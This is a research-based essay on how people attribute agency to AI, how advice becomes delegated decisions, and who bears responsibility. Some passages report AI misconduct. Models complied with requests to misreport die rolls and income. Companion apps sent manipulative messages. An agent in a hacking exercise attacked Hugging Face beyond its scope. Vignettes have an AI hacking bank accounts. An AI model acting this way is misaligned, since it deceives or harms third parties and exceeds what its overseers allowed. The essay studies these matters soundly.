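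The experiments show little about what makes people see autonomy in the first place, because participants read that Corion had it. The autonomous Corion also changed its own goals, which is closer to self-government than to the operational autonomy of current products. But people who read only about Corion's independence rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher than people who read that it had no independence. A company that advertises an agent's independence may therefore lead customers to attribute feelings to the agent, even if the company never mentions them.

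All the participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared the answers of 1,510 Prolific users and a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults to the same questionnaire. The two samples differed on 82% of the questions, and Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it. Participants were randomly assigned to read different descriptions of Corion, so the comparisons between the descriptions still hold for these participants, but the effects could be larger or smaller in the general public.

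### How many people think AI has a mind

That questionnaire belongs to a repeated American survey on AI, morality and sentience. In late 2024, 17% of the representative sample said that sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45% said they did not and 38% were unsure. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that one in five believed in existing sentient AI in 2023, so the belief did not clearly spread over the following year, even as chatbots became more common. Pauketat (2026) reported in *2025 End of Year Summary* that ratings of AI's mental capacities rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. Her institute ran the survey again in 2025.

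Other surveys give very different numbers. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) found that 67% of the 300 Americans they studied attributed some possibility of conscious experience to ChatGPT. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked how likely it was that AI with subjective experience existed by 2024. The median answer was 5% among a sample of the American public and 1% among AI researchers.

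These results are compatible. Colombatto and Fleming's 67% includes everyone who gave ChatGPT more than the lowest possible rating, so it would include someone who sees a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels something. That person could still answer "no" when asked whether sentient AI exists. Peters cites the study as showing that most participants "claimed that ChatGPT was conscious", but *AI and Consciousness* (2026) keeps the more accurate wording, "some possibility".

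The word "AI" is also ambiguous. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29% of people named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind, and 8% named robots or science fiction. So someone who says that sentient "robots/AIs" exist may not be thinking of ChatGPT.

The surveys also cover feelings and consciousness far more than intentions, so there is no good estimate of how many people think AI systems intend what they do. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter controls on AI, tested Americans' knowledge of what AI could do. Many correctly said that it could not feel genuine emotions, but just under half correctly said that it could deceive people, and even fewer that it could act to avoid being shut down. If the institute's answer key is right, many people expect too little agent-like behaviour from AI, which is the opposite mistake to anthropomorphism.

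### When "the AI decided" is only shorthand

A purchasing manager who says "The AI decided to drop the Leeds sawmill" could mean either of two things. She may mean only that the supplier ranking changed and the orders went elsewhere. If asked why, she would look at the prices and the AI's instructions. Or she may sincerely think that the AI made up its mind. She might then try to persuade it to reconsider, or expect it to hold the late deliveries against the sawmill even after someone had deleted all record of them.

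Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind a statement like "ChatGPT is conscious". A company may say this to sell a product while being ready to deny it. A survey respondent may give the answer that seems expected, and a member of an online fan group may be showing loyalty to the group. Someone who enjoys talking to a companion chatbot may imagine that it is conscious, as people do with characters in a film. Another person may adopt the idea as a working rule, to be on the safe side, without believing it. Peters places half-belief, belief and delusion after these. He separates the attitudes partly by whether the person uses the idea in reasoning and planning, and whether they would keep it despite contrary evidence.

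Researchers can easily miss these differences because studies of AI consciousness have relied on self-reports. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 participants either watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Those who saw the companion video rated the models higher on capacities such as having intentions. The video may have changed their beliefs, or taught them a way of talking that they then used on the questionnaire.

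A man who insists that chatbots feel nothing may still feel guilty after insulting one, and a questionnaire would record only his denial. Researchers can also make the reverse mistake of inferring people's beliefs from their behavior. In the politeness experiment, researchers who looked only at the ratings might have concluded that people thought the computer had feelings.

A better study would test how people use the idea that a program makes decisions. Researchers could offer a plain alternative ("the program's ranking changed") and see who rejects it as inaccurate. They could ask people to predict what the assistant will do next when the two descriptions imply different answers, and pay for correct predictions. Or they could explain how the ranking works and see who stops talking about decisions. The last result would need careful interpretation, because a person may understand the ranking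 and still reasonably say "decided", as chess players do about their computers.

### Attachment

Feelings for a system can also lead people to treat it as an agent. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 27% of American adults online used AI for emotional or social purposes. Asked how much they would miss talking to it about personal matters, 24% of 1,000 such users said a lot and another 40% said a bit. Consistent with Epley's third cause, 32% of the least sociable users said they would miss it a lot, compared with 19% of the most sociable.

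But the two groups were about equally likely to say that AI ever seemed to want to keep them talking, at 27% and 25%. In this survey, low sociability was associated with missing the system more, but hardly with thinking it wanted something. The question is also ambiguous, since a user may say yes because she thinks the company designed the product to hold her attention, which is often true.

Becoming attached to a machine might also lead people to attribute feelings and needs to it. In their review, Freire and colleagues describe an analysis of 582 posts about mental health on a Reddit forum for Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users treated the chatbot as having emotions and needs that they had to look after, occasionally before their own. Someone who has spent months caring for a companion in this way has a reason to resist the idea that it never had feelings or needs. The posts came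 from people who chose to write about the subject, so they cannot show how common this is. Another study in the review found that people who saw a companion as more human-like were more attached to it, though the attachment could be a cause of that perception, an effect of it, or both.

Companies have some control over whether people treat machines as agents. According to Freire and colleagues, an audit found companion apps that answered a user's goodbye with manipulative messages to keep the conversation going. The app Flourish did not, so the messages were a design choice. Telling a user that her companion is sad to see her go gives her a reason to think it wants something, and keeps her on the app for a few more minutes.

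### How a private habit becomes a social fact

Treating machines as agents becomes harder to avoid when a group shares a vocabulary that describes them that way. "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" makes a product the subject of a verb normally used for speakers, and Freire and colleagues think such sentences encourage people to see the product as a speaker. They cite Ibrahim and Cheng, who found that anthropomorphic sentences are becoming more common in the abstracts of computer-science papers. An engineer who writes that a model "decided" something may know exactly what she means, but a new colleague picks up the word without her reservations.

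Product design gives people features to describe in the language of agency, such as a name, a voice or a memory of last week's conversation. Peters notes that Replika's owners market it as an "empathetic friend" that cares, while stating on a help page on their site that it is not sentient. Job titles go further, because they affect how people behave towards a system as well as how they talk about it. ScholarPeer, a system for reviewing scientific papers, has AI agents in the role of "senior reviewers". Freire and colleagues object that reviewing depends on belonging to a research community, and that these agents do not belong to one.

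A title can start as a joke or a piece of marketing and become real in one sense. The philosopher John Searle explained how in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). A wall physically keeps people out if it is too high to climb. If it crumbles to a line of stones and people still treat the line as a boundary, the stones keep people out because everyone accepts that they mark a border. Searle's formula for this is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of printed plastic counts as a £20 note in Britain, which gives its holder powers that the plastic alone could not.

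The furniture firm could give its assistant a status in the same way. It lists the assistant in the staff directory as "Buyer, Timber". Sawmills begin to address their offers to the buyer, and the accounts department pays any invoice with the buyer's approval. Among these people, the assistant's output now counts as the firm's consent, and a sawmill can plan its week around it. None of them has to believe that the assistant has a mind, just as nobody has to believe that the plastic in a banknote is special. Even an accounts clerk who thinks the title is silly helps to maintain the arrangement when she waits for the buyer's approval.

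Collective acceptance can make the assistant the firm's buyer, but it cannot give the assistant intentions. Everyone concerned could believe that it is fond of the Leeds sawmill and still be wrong. Searle himself denied that a computer could understand anything merely by running a program. Still, the role makes it more natural to attribute intentions to the assistant, because people are used to explaining what a buyer does by asking what the buyer wanted. The role is at best an incomplete copy of the human one, since a human buyer has duties and can be dismissed for neglecting them, whereas the firm has to answer for its software.

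### What could speed the shift or slow it

More people now use machines that they might treat as agents. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults in May 2026 had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. It is less clear whether using AI leads people to believe that it is conscious or sentient. Colombatto and Fleming found that the more people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. But when Pauketat and colleagues compared Prolific users with a representative sample, the Prolific users were more likely to have held a conversation with a robot or AI (64% against 29%) and less likely to think that sentient AI existed (11% against 17%). Prolific users were also better educated and less religious, so their experience with AI may not be the reason fewer of them held this belief.

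The psychology suggests that whether people treat a machine as an agent depends more on the kind of product than on how much they use it. People have more reason to wonder about the intentions of a system that works for hours, changes its plans and does things its user did not expect than about those of a program that answers one question at a time. Voices, lasting memories and human job titles should have the same effect, and companies that earn money from users' attachment have reason to add them.

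Plainer product design could slow the shift, and so could familiarity, if people get used to talking software as they apparently got used to desktop computers. Fear might slow it or speed it up. The Corion experiments suggest that people find an independent AI slightly more threatening, which may make a customer reluctant to give it money to spend, but only because she already sees it as an agent.

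Public opinion is a stronger obstacle to formal recognition. In June 2026, a poll of 2,585 registered American voters found that 77% wanted AI always to be treated as a tool under human control, according to The Lion's *Poll* (2026). Only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, though the figure was 21% among those aged 18 to 29. Giving an AI system a role at work requires much less agreement. A voter who would never grant such a system rights may still send invoices to one with the job title "Buyer, Timber" in order to get paid.

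## How advice turns into delegated decisions

An AI assistant's advice becomes a delegated decision when it takes effect without anyone acting on it. Suppose a furniture firm's assistant prepares a timber order while the purchasing manager is off sick. The order is only advice if it waits in her inbox, but if it goes out anyway, the firm has delegated the decision to the assistant, even though the sawmill that sends the invoice assumes somebody at the firm decided to buy.

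### From a suggestion to an order nobody sees

Engineers had a finer scale for this long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and proposed levels ranging from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the common idea that a system is either automated or not. The table gives the ten levels roughly as engineers usually quote them, with the timber order as an example.

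| Level | What the computer does | The timber order | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The clerk compares sawmills herself | No order |
| 2 | Lists all the options | It lists 30 sawmills | No order |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows the best three | No order |
| 4 | Recommends one | It recommends the Leeds sawmill | No order |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | It orders once the manager clicks "yes" | No order |
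| 6 | Acts unless a person objects in time | It orders at noon unless she clicks "stop" | The order goes out |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | It orders and emails her | The order goes out |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | She can look the order up | The order goes out |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program selects the case | She hears about unusual orders | The order goes out |
| 10 | Acts without regard to people | She can neither see nor stop it | The order goes out |

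On this scale, delegation begins at level 6, but shortlists, at level 3, are hard to classify. No timber arrives unless the manager orders it, but the 27 sawmills left off her list lose the business unless she looks for them. The firm has therefore delegated the decision to exclude them, even though it thinks of the shortlist as advice. An employer likewise delegates the rejection of most job applicants if its software shows the recruiter only the top 20.

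The levels also describe people's formal authority but reveal little about how much attention they pay. A manager who approves 40 orders in two minutes without opening any of them is at level 5, but the firm would buy much the same timber at level 7. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but according to Sheridan's book, it was never meant to. Engineers later refined the scale by separately grading how much of the information gathering, analysis, decision-making and action a machine performs.

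### Handing over decisions without believing in a mind

People can delegate to a machine without attributing intentions to it, as they do with the line of code that reorders screws, which works at level 7 or 8. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of 596 Americans chose to leave a small reporting task to a very simple program after being shown how it worked.

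Believing that machines have minds could make people more or less willing to delegate decisions to them. In 2014, Adam Waytz and two colleagues put 100 people in a driving simulator. People trusted the self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice than when it had none of these. But a pleasant voice can reassure passengers who don't think the car has intentions.

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) found that people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions, such as those in medicine and war, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. This suggests that people would accept such decisions more readily from a machine that seemed to have more of a mind.

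Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming (2025) asked 410 people to rate a language model's mental capacities, then let them revise their answers to a task after seeing its advice. People who thought the model more intelligent took more of its advice, whereas those who credited it with more capacity for experiences such as emotions tended to take less. The results are correlations, but they suggest that the effect of believing in a machine mind depends on which capacities people attribute to it.

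These studies measured trust, approval and advice-taking, but did not test whether people would hand over authority. Researchers could test this more directly by giving all participants the same purchasing assistant with the same track record, persuading half of them that it had aims of its own, and comparing how large a budget each group gave it.

### Why people follow machine advice or ignore it

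Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid's instructions were wrong, students followed them about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted them.

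Experts can also be swayed by wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Other experiments found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked people to predict business students' performance from their applications. Participants could then stake their bonus on a statistical model's predictions or on a person's. Those who had seen the model make predictions, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

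Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found what they called algorithm appreciation. They asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice, and said that it came either from an algorithm or from other people. They measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

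If a clerk guesses that the firm needs 40 planks, is told 60 and settles on 49, the clerk has moved 9/20 of the way toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 when advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when the same advice was labelled as coming from people.

Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, while the aversion in Dietvorst's experiments appeared mainly after people had seen it make one. People are also much more willing to use an algorithm when they have a little control over it. In a later experiment by Dietvorst's team, 32% of participants chose to use a model whose forecasts they could not change, compared with about three-quarters of those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten points. A firm's staff may likewise accept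 an automatic buyer more readily if it has a "stop" button, even if nobody ever presses it.

People who use chatbots every day seem to forgive errors more easily. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants recorded video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices. They most commonly reported feeling more able to shape their lives, and this mattered more to them than the chatbot's accuracy. A chatbot promised one business owner, Rhonda, a presentation for investors, but failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She made the slides herself and kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her in larger ways, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student said of the chatbot, "It isn't supposed to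 be reliable", after receiving investment advice that included a made-up figure.

Beacock and colleagues think that theories in which trust grows with good performance and shrinks with errors don't describe this well. Their sample limits that conclusion, because they recruited only daily chatbot users and so missed anyone who had given up after a bad mistake. Google funded the study, and several of its authors work there. The participants mostly used chatbots, so they could read an answer before acting on it. This makes errors easier to forgive than when software has already acted, for example by spending the user's money.

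The people with the least stable lives used chatbots for the most sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. Angela, who was working several jobs after losing a parent, called her chatbot an adviser and a "big sister". Isaac, a young man in Singapore who already felt in charge of his life, often used AI to look things up and noticed no such gain.

### Cheating through a machine

People may also delegate a task because they would rather not do it themselves. Köbis and colleagues tested this with a standard measure of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen, reported each number and earned that many US cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting would earn 35 cents and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

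In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had to leave the reporting to a program. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Stated, for each possible roll, the number to report | About 75% |
| Training examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% |
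| Goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. The rates among those who chose to delegate were nearly the same.

Köbis and colleagues propose that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" can hardly miss that she is asking for a lie. If she instead turns a dial towards profit, she leaves the method to the program and can tell herself that she never asked for a lie. This does not explain why honesty also fell by 20 points among people who wrote explicit rules, a drop the researchers had not expected. Perhaps writing one dishonest rule is easier than telling ten separate lies.

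The fall in honesty from 95% to 15% may exaggerate how much the dial increased cheating. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues also ran their analysis on the size of the reported numbers, which avoids this problem, and their main findings held.

The other two studies used language models. In one, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English for a human agent and for a machine agent. They asked for dishonesty about equally often in both cases, roughly a quarter of the time by their own description. When asked to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, although obeying would have earned them more. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Giving machines the instructions meant for people, and people those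 meant for machines, made little difference.

In the last study, which used taxes, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. This time people asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked humans to, requesting that they declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0%. When the instruction was to declare nothing, machine agents obeyed 61% of the time and human agents 26%. But Köbis and colleagues also report that human agents were no more likely than machines to declare the full income, which both did in 35% of cases. The human agents who disobeyed often compromised by declaring part of the income (39% of all cases), which machines seldom did (4%).

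Köbis and colleagues then tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness made GPT-4 mostly honest in the die task, but the three newer models still mostly cheated. Only an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's request, worked on all four models in that task. A firm that relied on such bans would have to foresee each kind of misconduct and write a ban for it. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not show how the models of 2026 would respond. The findings about people are less likely to become outdated. A manager who tells her assistant to "get timber costs down" is giving an instruction much closer to the dial than to the rules.

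Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) describes a game in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a shared pot. If the pot misses its target, everyone risks losing what they kept. Groups whose members delegated to artificial agents reached the target more often, possibly because delegating committed them to a plan they might have abandoned mid-game. People can also use human agents to act less scrupulously on their behalf. In an older experiment described in the same paper, people who could pick a human agent to share out money tended to pick whoever would give away the least.

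### Why checking thins out

Most firms that delegate intend to keep checking the results. Suppose that a large retailer's software makes 1,000 purchasing decisions a day and that 1% of them, or ten, are wrong. An employee takes three minutes to review each decision and catches half of the errors. She would need 3,000 minutes a day, so the firm has to pay for 50 hours of work to prevent five errors. In general,

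$$\text{hours per prevented error} = \frac{t}{e \times c}$$

where *t* is the review time in hours, *e* the error rate and *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Here that comes to 0.05 / (0.01 × 0.5), or ten hours. If reviewers cost £20 an hour, each prevented error costs £200, which is a bad bargain for a wrong box of screws and a very good one for a lorryload of the wrong oak.

If the software improves until only one decision in 1,000 is wrong, preventing an error takes 100 hours of checking. The improvement therefore weakens the case for checking, even if each remaining error does as much damage as before.

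Hurried checking can also look efficient. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each decision and catch only one of the original ten errors, the firm pays for under six hours of work to prevent that error. This is cheaper per error than the careful review, but nine errors now get through instead of five. A manager who looks only at the cost per error would choose the hurried review. The firm may then check only large orders, and later only those that draw complaints.

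Something like this pressure already exists in programming. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. In a study of how customers use its models, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic gives as one possible reason that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments.

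### How far delegation has gone

People sometimes have better reasons than fatigue for checking an AI agent less. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from stepping in 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times on average, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff who saw better results had good reason to step in less. Software work still accounted for nearly half of the agent actions Anthropic examined among its customers, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

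Handing over a whole task is also different from handing over a decision. In September 2025, eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reported that more users were trusting Claude to complete entire tasks. A user who asks for a complete report and reads it before sending it is still taking advice. Anthropic later said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That figure covers work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

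Rent setting is an example from outside the AI companies. In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and accused it of helping them avoid competing on price. RealPage denied wrongdoing. According to the complaint, landlords could switch on a setting that accepted recommendations automatically. A landlord who used that setting moved from level 5 to level 6 or 7, probably without thinking of it as giving a machine authority.

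In the best-known case in government, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual assistant called Diella as minister for public procurement in September 2025. Diella had been helping people obtain official documents online since January. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders from the ministries and make the tenders free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running a virtual minister, but it did not give the software a minister's powers. The constitution reserves ministerial posts for people eligible to stand for parliament, who must be adult citizens.

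Diella's title therefore gave it no legal authority to decide anything. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight. If Diella only ranks bids and officials award the contract, it works at level 4. If its choice takes effect unless an official objects, it works at level 6 and the state has delegated the award, regardless of whose name is on the decree. The announcement did not make clear which arrangement Rama intended.

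### What happens to the person who delegates

Somebody who delegates a task still has to supervise it, which is a different job from doing it. Sheridan's *Automation* divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Sheridan lists deskilling and misplaced trust among the ways such work can alienate people.

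A supervisor may lose track of a situation long before she loses her skills. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task*, compared several levels of automation in a computer simulation. When everything worked normally, operators benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions. When the automation failed, operators who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. The furniture firm's manager could have the same trouble if the assistant broke down in a week when she did not know what was already on order.

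Some evidence from medicine points to a longer-lasting loss of skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before the centres introduced software for spotting growths and some after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. But its design does address the relevant question of how well people perform once the help is gone.

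People may also never learn a skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools, some with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored about 50% on average and the others 67%. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things generally did better than those who just had it write the code.

A person's judgment can suffer if she stops trusting it. Lila, one of the chatbot users Beacock and colleagues interviewed, often got stuck having ChatGPT revise the same work email. She said she had come to believe that its writing was much better than anything she could produce, and she then blamed herself for the wasted time. People with more confidence in their own judgment tended to give up on a bad answer or switch to another chatbot. Travis was glad of the help with data analysis, but he caught himself about to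 ask a chatbot for a simple sum and feared he was "getting dumb".

Feeling in control may be a poor guide to how much a person can do alone. Koh, in Singapore, used AI to learn about support for his autistic son and no longer felt out of control when he dealt with clinicians. He may have become better at questioning them. Beacock and colleagues could not tell whether people in general had become more capable, because they recorded how people felt and did not test their abilities.

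People do not always want to delegate a task, even a dull one. In the last two studies by Köbis and colleagues, participants did the reporting themselves and also delegated it to both humans and machines. Afterwards, 74% of participants in each study said they would rather do it themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated.

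## Who is held responsible when an AI system acts

Somebody usually has to answer for a decision, even if nobody made it personally. Suppose the furniture firm's purchasing manager types "get timber costs down", and the AI assistant orders £9,000 worth of oak from a cheap new supplier that felled it illegally in a protected forest. The manager did not choose the supplier, the company that trained the model did not know about the forest, and fining the assistant would achieve little. Some philosophers think nobody is responsible in such cases. But when psychologists describe them to members of the public, people generally blame somebody, and sometimes they blame the machine.

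### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, contrasts machines that learn with ordinary objects such as candles. People know roughly what a candle does, so a man who lights one accepts responsibility for the result, even if he burns down his house. If the candle explodes, which he could not have expected, the manufacturer is responsible instead. A machine that learns fits neither case, because it changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise average waiting times, but could not have predicted this wait. The wait is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial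 and error has to make errors.

In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considered blaming the programmers, the commanding officer and the weapon itself, and rejected all three. His argument and Matthias's combine into one:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could foresee it.
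2. Nobody has that much control or foresight over everything a learning system does.
3. The system cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harms that learning systems cause.

Sparrow argues that machines cannot be held responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer. He concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because the ethics of war requires somebody to answer for wrongful deaths. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so he expects the responsibility gap to widen.

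*Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much people strongly feel somebody should bear. By this definition, a harm that is nobody's fault does not always create a gap. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Most people feel a mismatch about the surrendering soldiers but not about the lost vehicle. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) add that, besides nobody to blame, there may be nobody who can explain the decision to the victim, nobody who answers for it to the public, or nobody who sees it as their job to prevent the next harm.

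### Whether control and foresight are really missing

People are often responsible for taking a risk even if they could not foresee the particular harm. The furniture manager could not have named the supplier, but she could have foreseen that a buyer told only to cut costs might buy something illegal. OpenAI could hardly have predicted the details of the attack on Hugging Face, but it is easier to foresee that agents given a hacking exercise and an internet connection might hack something outside the exercise.

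Matthias touches on this reply in a footnote. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but says this is different from being responsible for one particular wait. The distinction is sound, but it matters less in practice than he suggests, because a victim can often get compensation, an apology and a safer product from whoever decided to sell. He also considers having a human expert check every result. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in poor rural areas, where there is no expert to check. His argument holds for the rural clinic, but not for a firm that dismissed a competent clerk to save money.

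Responsibility is harder to assign when everybody took reasonable care. The designers of the cancer software sensibly chose to risk more false alarms in order to miss fewer tumours, but a healthy patient may still spend a month believing that she has cancer. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that people can be responsible even then. He borrows an example in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver has done nothing wrong, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology. For Kiener, a person is answerable in this way if she caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, even if she was not at fault.

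If software drives the lorry, Kiener finds many people who may owe an answer, including the engineers, the testers, the compliance staff, the designers of the warning display and the user. He therefore thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, and that the difficulty is dealing with the abundance. If 40 people each owe an explanation, each can point to the other 39. Kiener's kind of responsibility is also weaker than the kind Sparrow had in mind, because someone can owe an explanation without being to blame. The family of a soldier killed while surrendering may want a culprit, and an explanation from a blameless engineer would not provide one.

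Another proposal is for somebody to accept responsibility in advance. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could do so before an army used an autonomous weapon. A director of the furniture firm could similarly sign a statement that she will answer for whatever the assistant buys. This settles who must pay, explain or resign, and gives her a good reason to limit the assistant's budget. It doesn't make her guilty of choosing the illegal oak, so in that respect she is like an insurer. The arrangement depends on her being free to refuse, which a junior employee might not be.

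Some critics suspect that the gap is largely an excuse. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that whether a gap appears depends on how people choose to design and use machines. If a company sells a system whose behaviour it cannot predict, the lack of control results from the company's own decision. This argument seems right for products that the company could have tested for longer or sold with fewer permissions, but it is less convincing for the cancer software, because doing without it would also harm patients.

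The claim that the machine itself cannot be responsible has held up better. A system could have intentions, in some senses that philosophers defend, and still be unable to make amends. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as a precaution, and hardly anyone would regard that as justice for Hugging Face.

### The nearest human

A person can also get too much of the blame. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who had little control over an automated system but is blamed when it fails. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame and protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

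In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. American accident investigators criticised her inattention as well as Uber's poor safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. The company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

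Vasquez was partly at fault, so the case supports Elish's idea only in the sense that she received too large a share of the blame. Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a machine that rarely required her to step in, and engineers had known for decades that people do such jobs badly.

### Who chose the harmful act

Experiments show some of the conditions in which people blame the human or the machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants stories about Henry Brown, whose AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved, and whether each could have foreseen the outcome.

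In the first study, with 50 participants, Brown asked the AI only to "generate money quickly". On average, participants rated the AI 80 and Brown 42 for causing the losses, and the AI 78 and Brown 45 for blame. The effect size for blame was 0.66, meaning the average difference between the AI's and Brown's ratings was about two-thirds of the typical variation in that difference between participants.

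The second study had about 160 participants and three versions of the story. When Brown told the AI to hack the bank, participants blamed him much more than the AI (87 against 47, an effect size of 0.96). When he asked only for money and the AI chose the method, they blamed the AI more (74 against 50, an effect size of 0.48). Ratings hardly changed in the third version, where Brown only told the AI about his political projects and it chose both the goal and the method. Participants still rated Brown's blame at 49 in that version, although it is hard to see what he had done wrong.

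The third study, with 160 new participants, swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human hacked the bank. The table combines the average blame ratings from the second and third studies.

| What the human or AI did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on instructions | 87 | 47 |
| Asked the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
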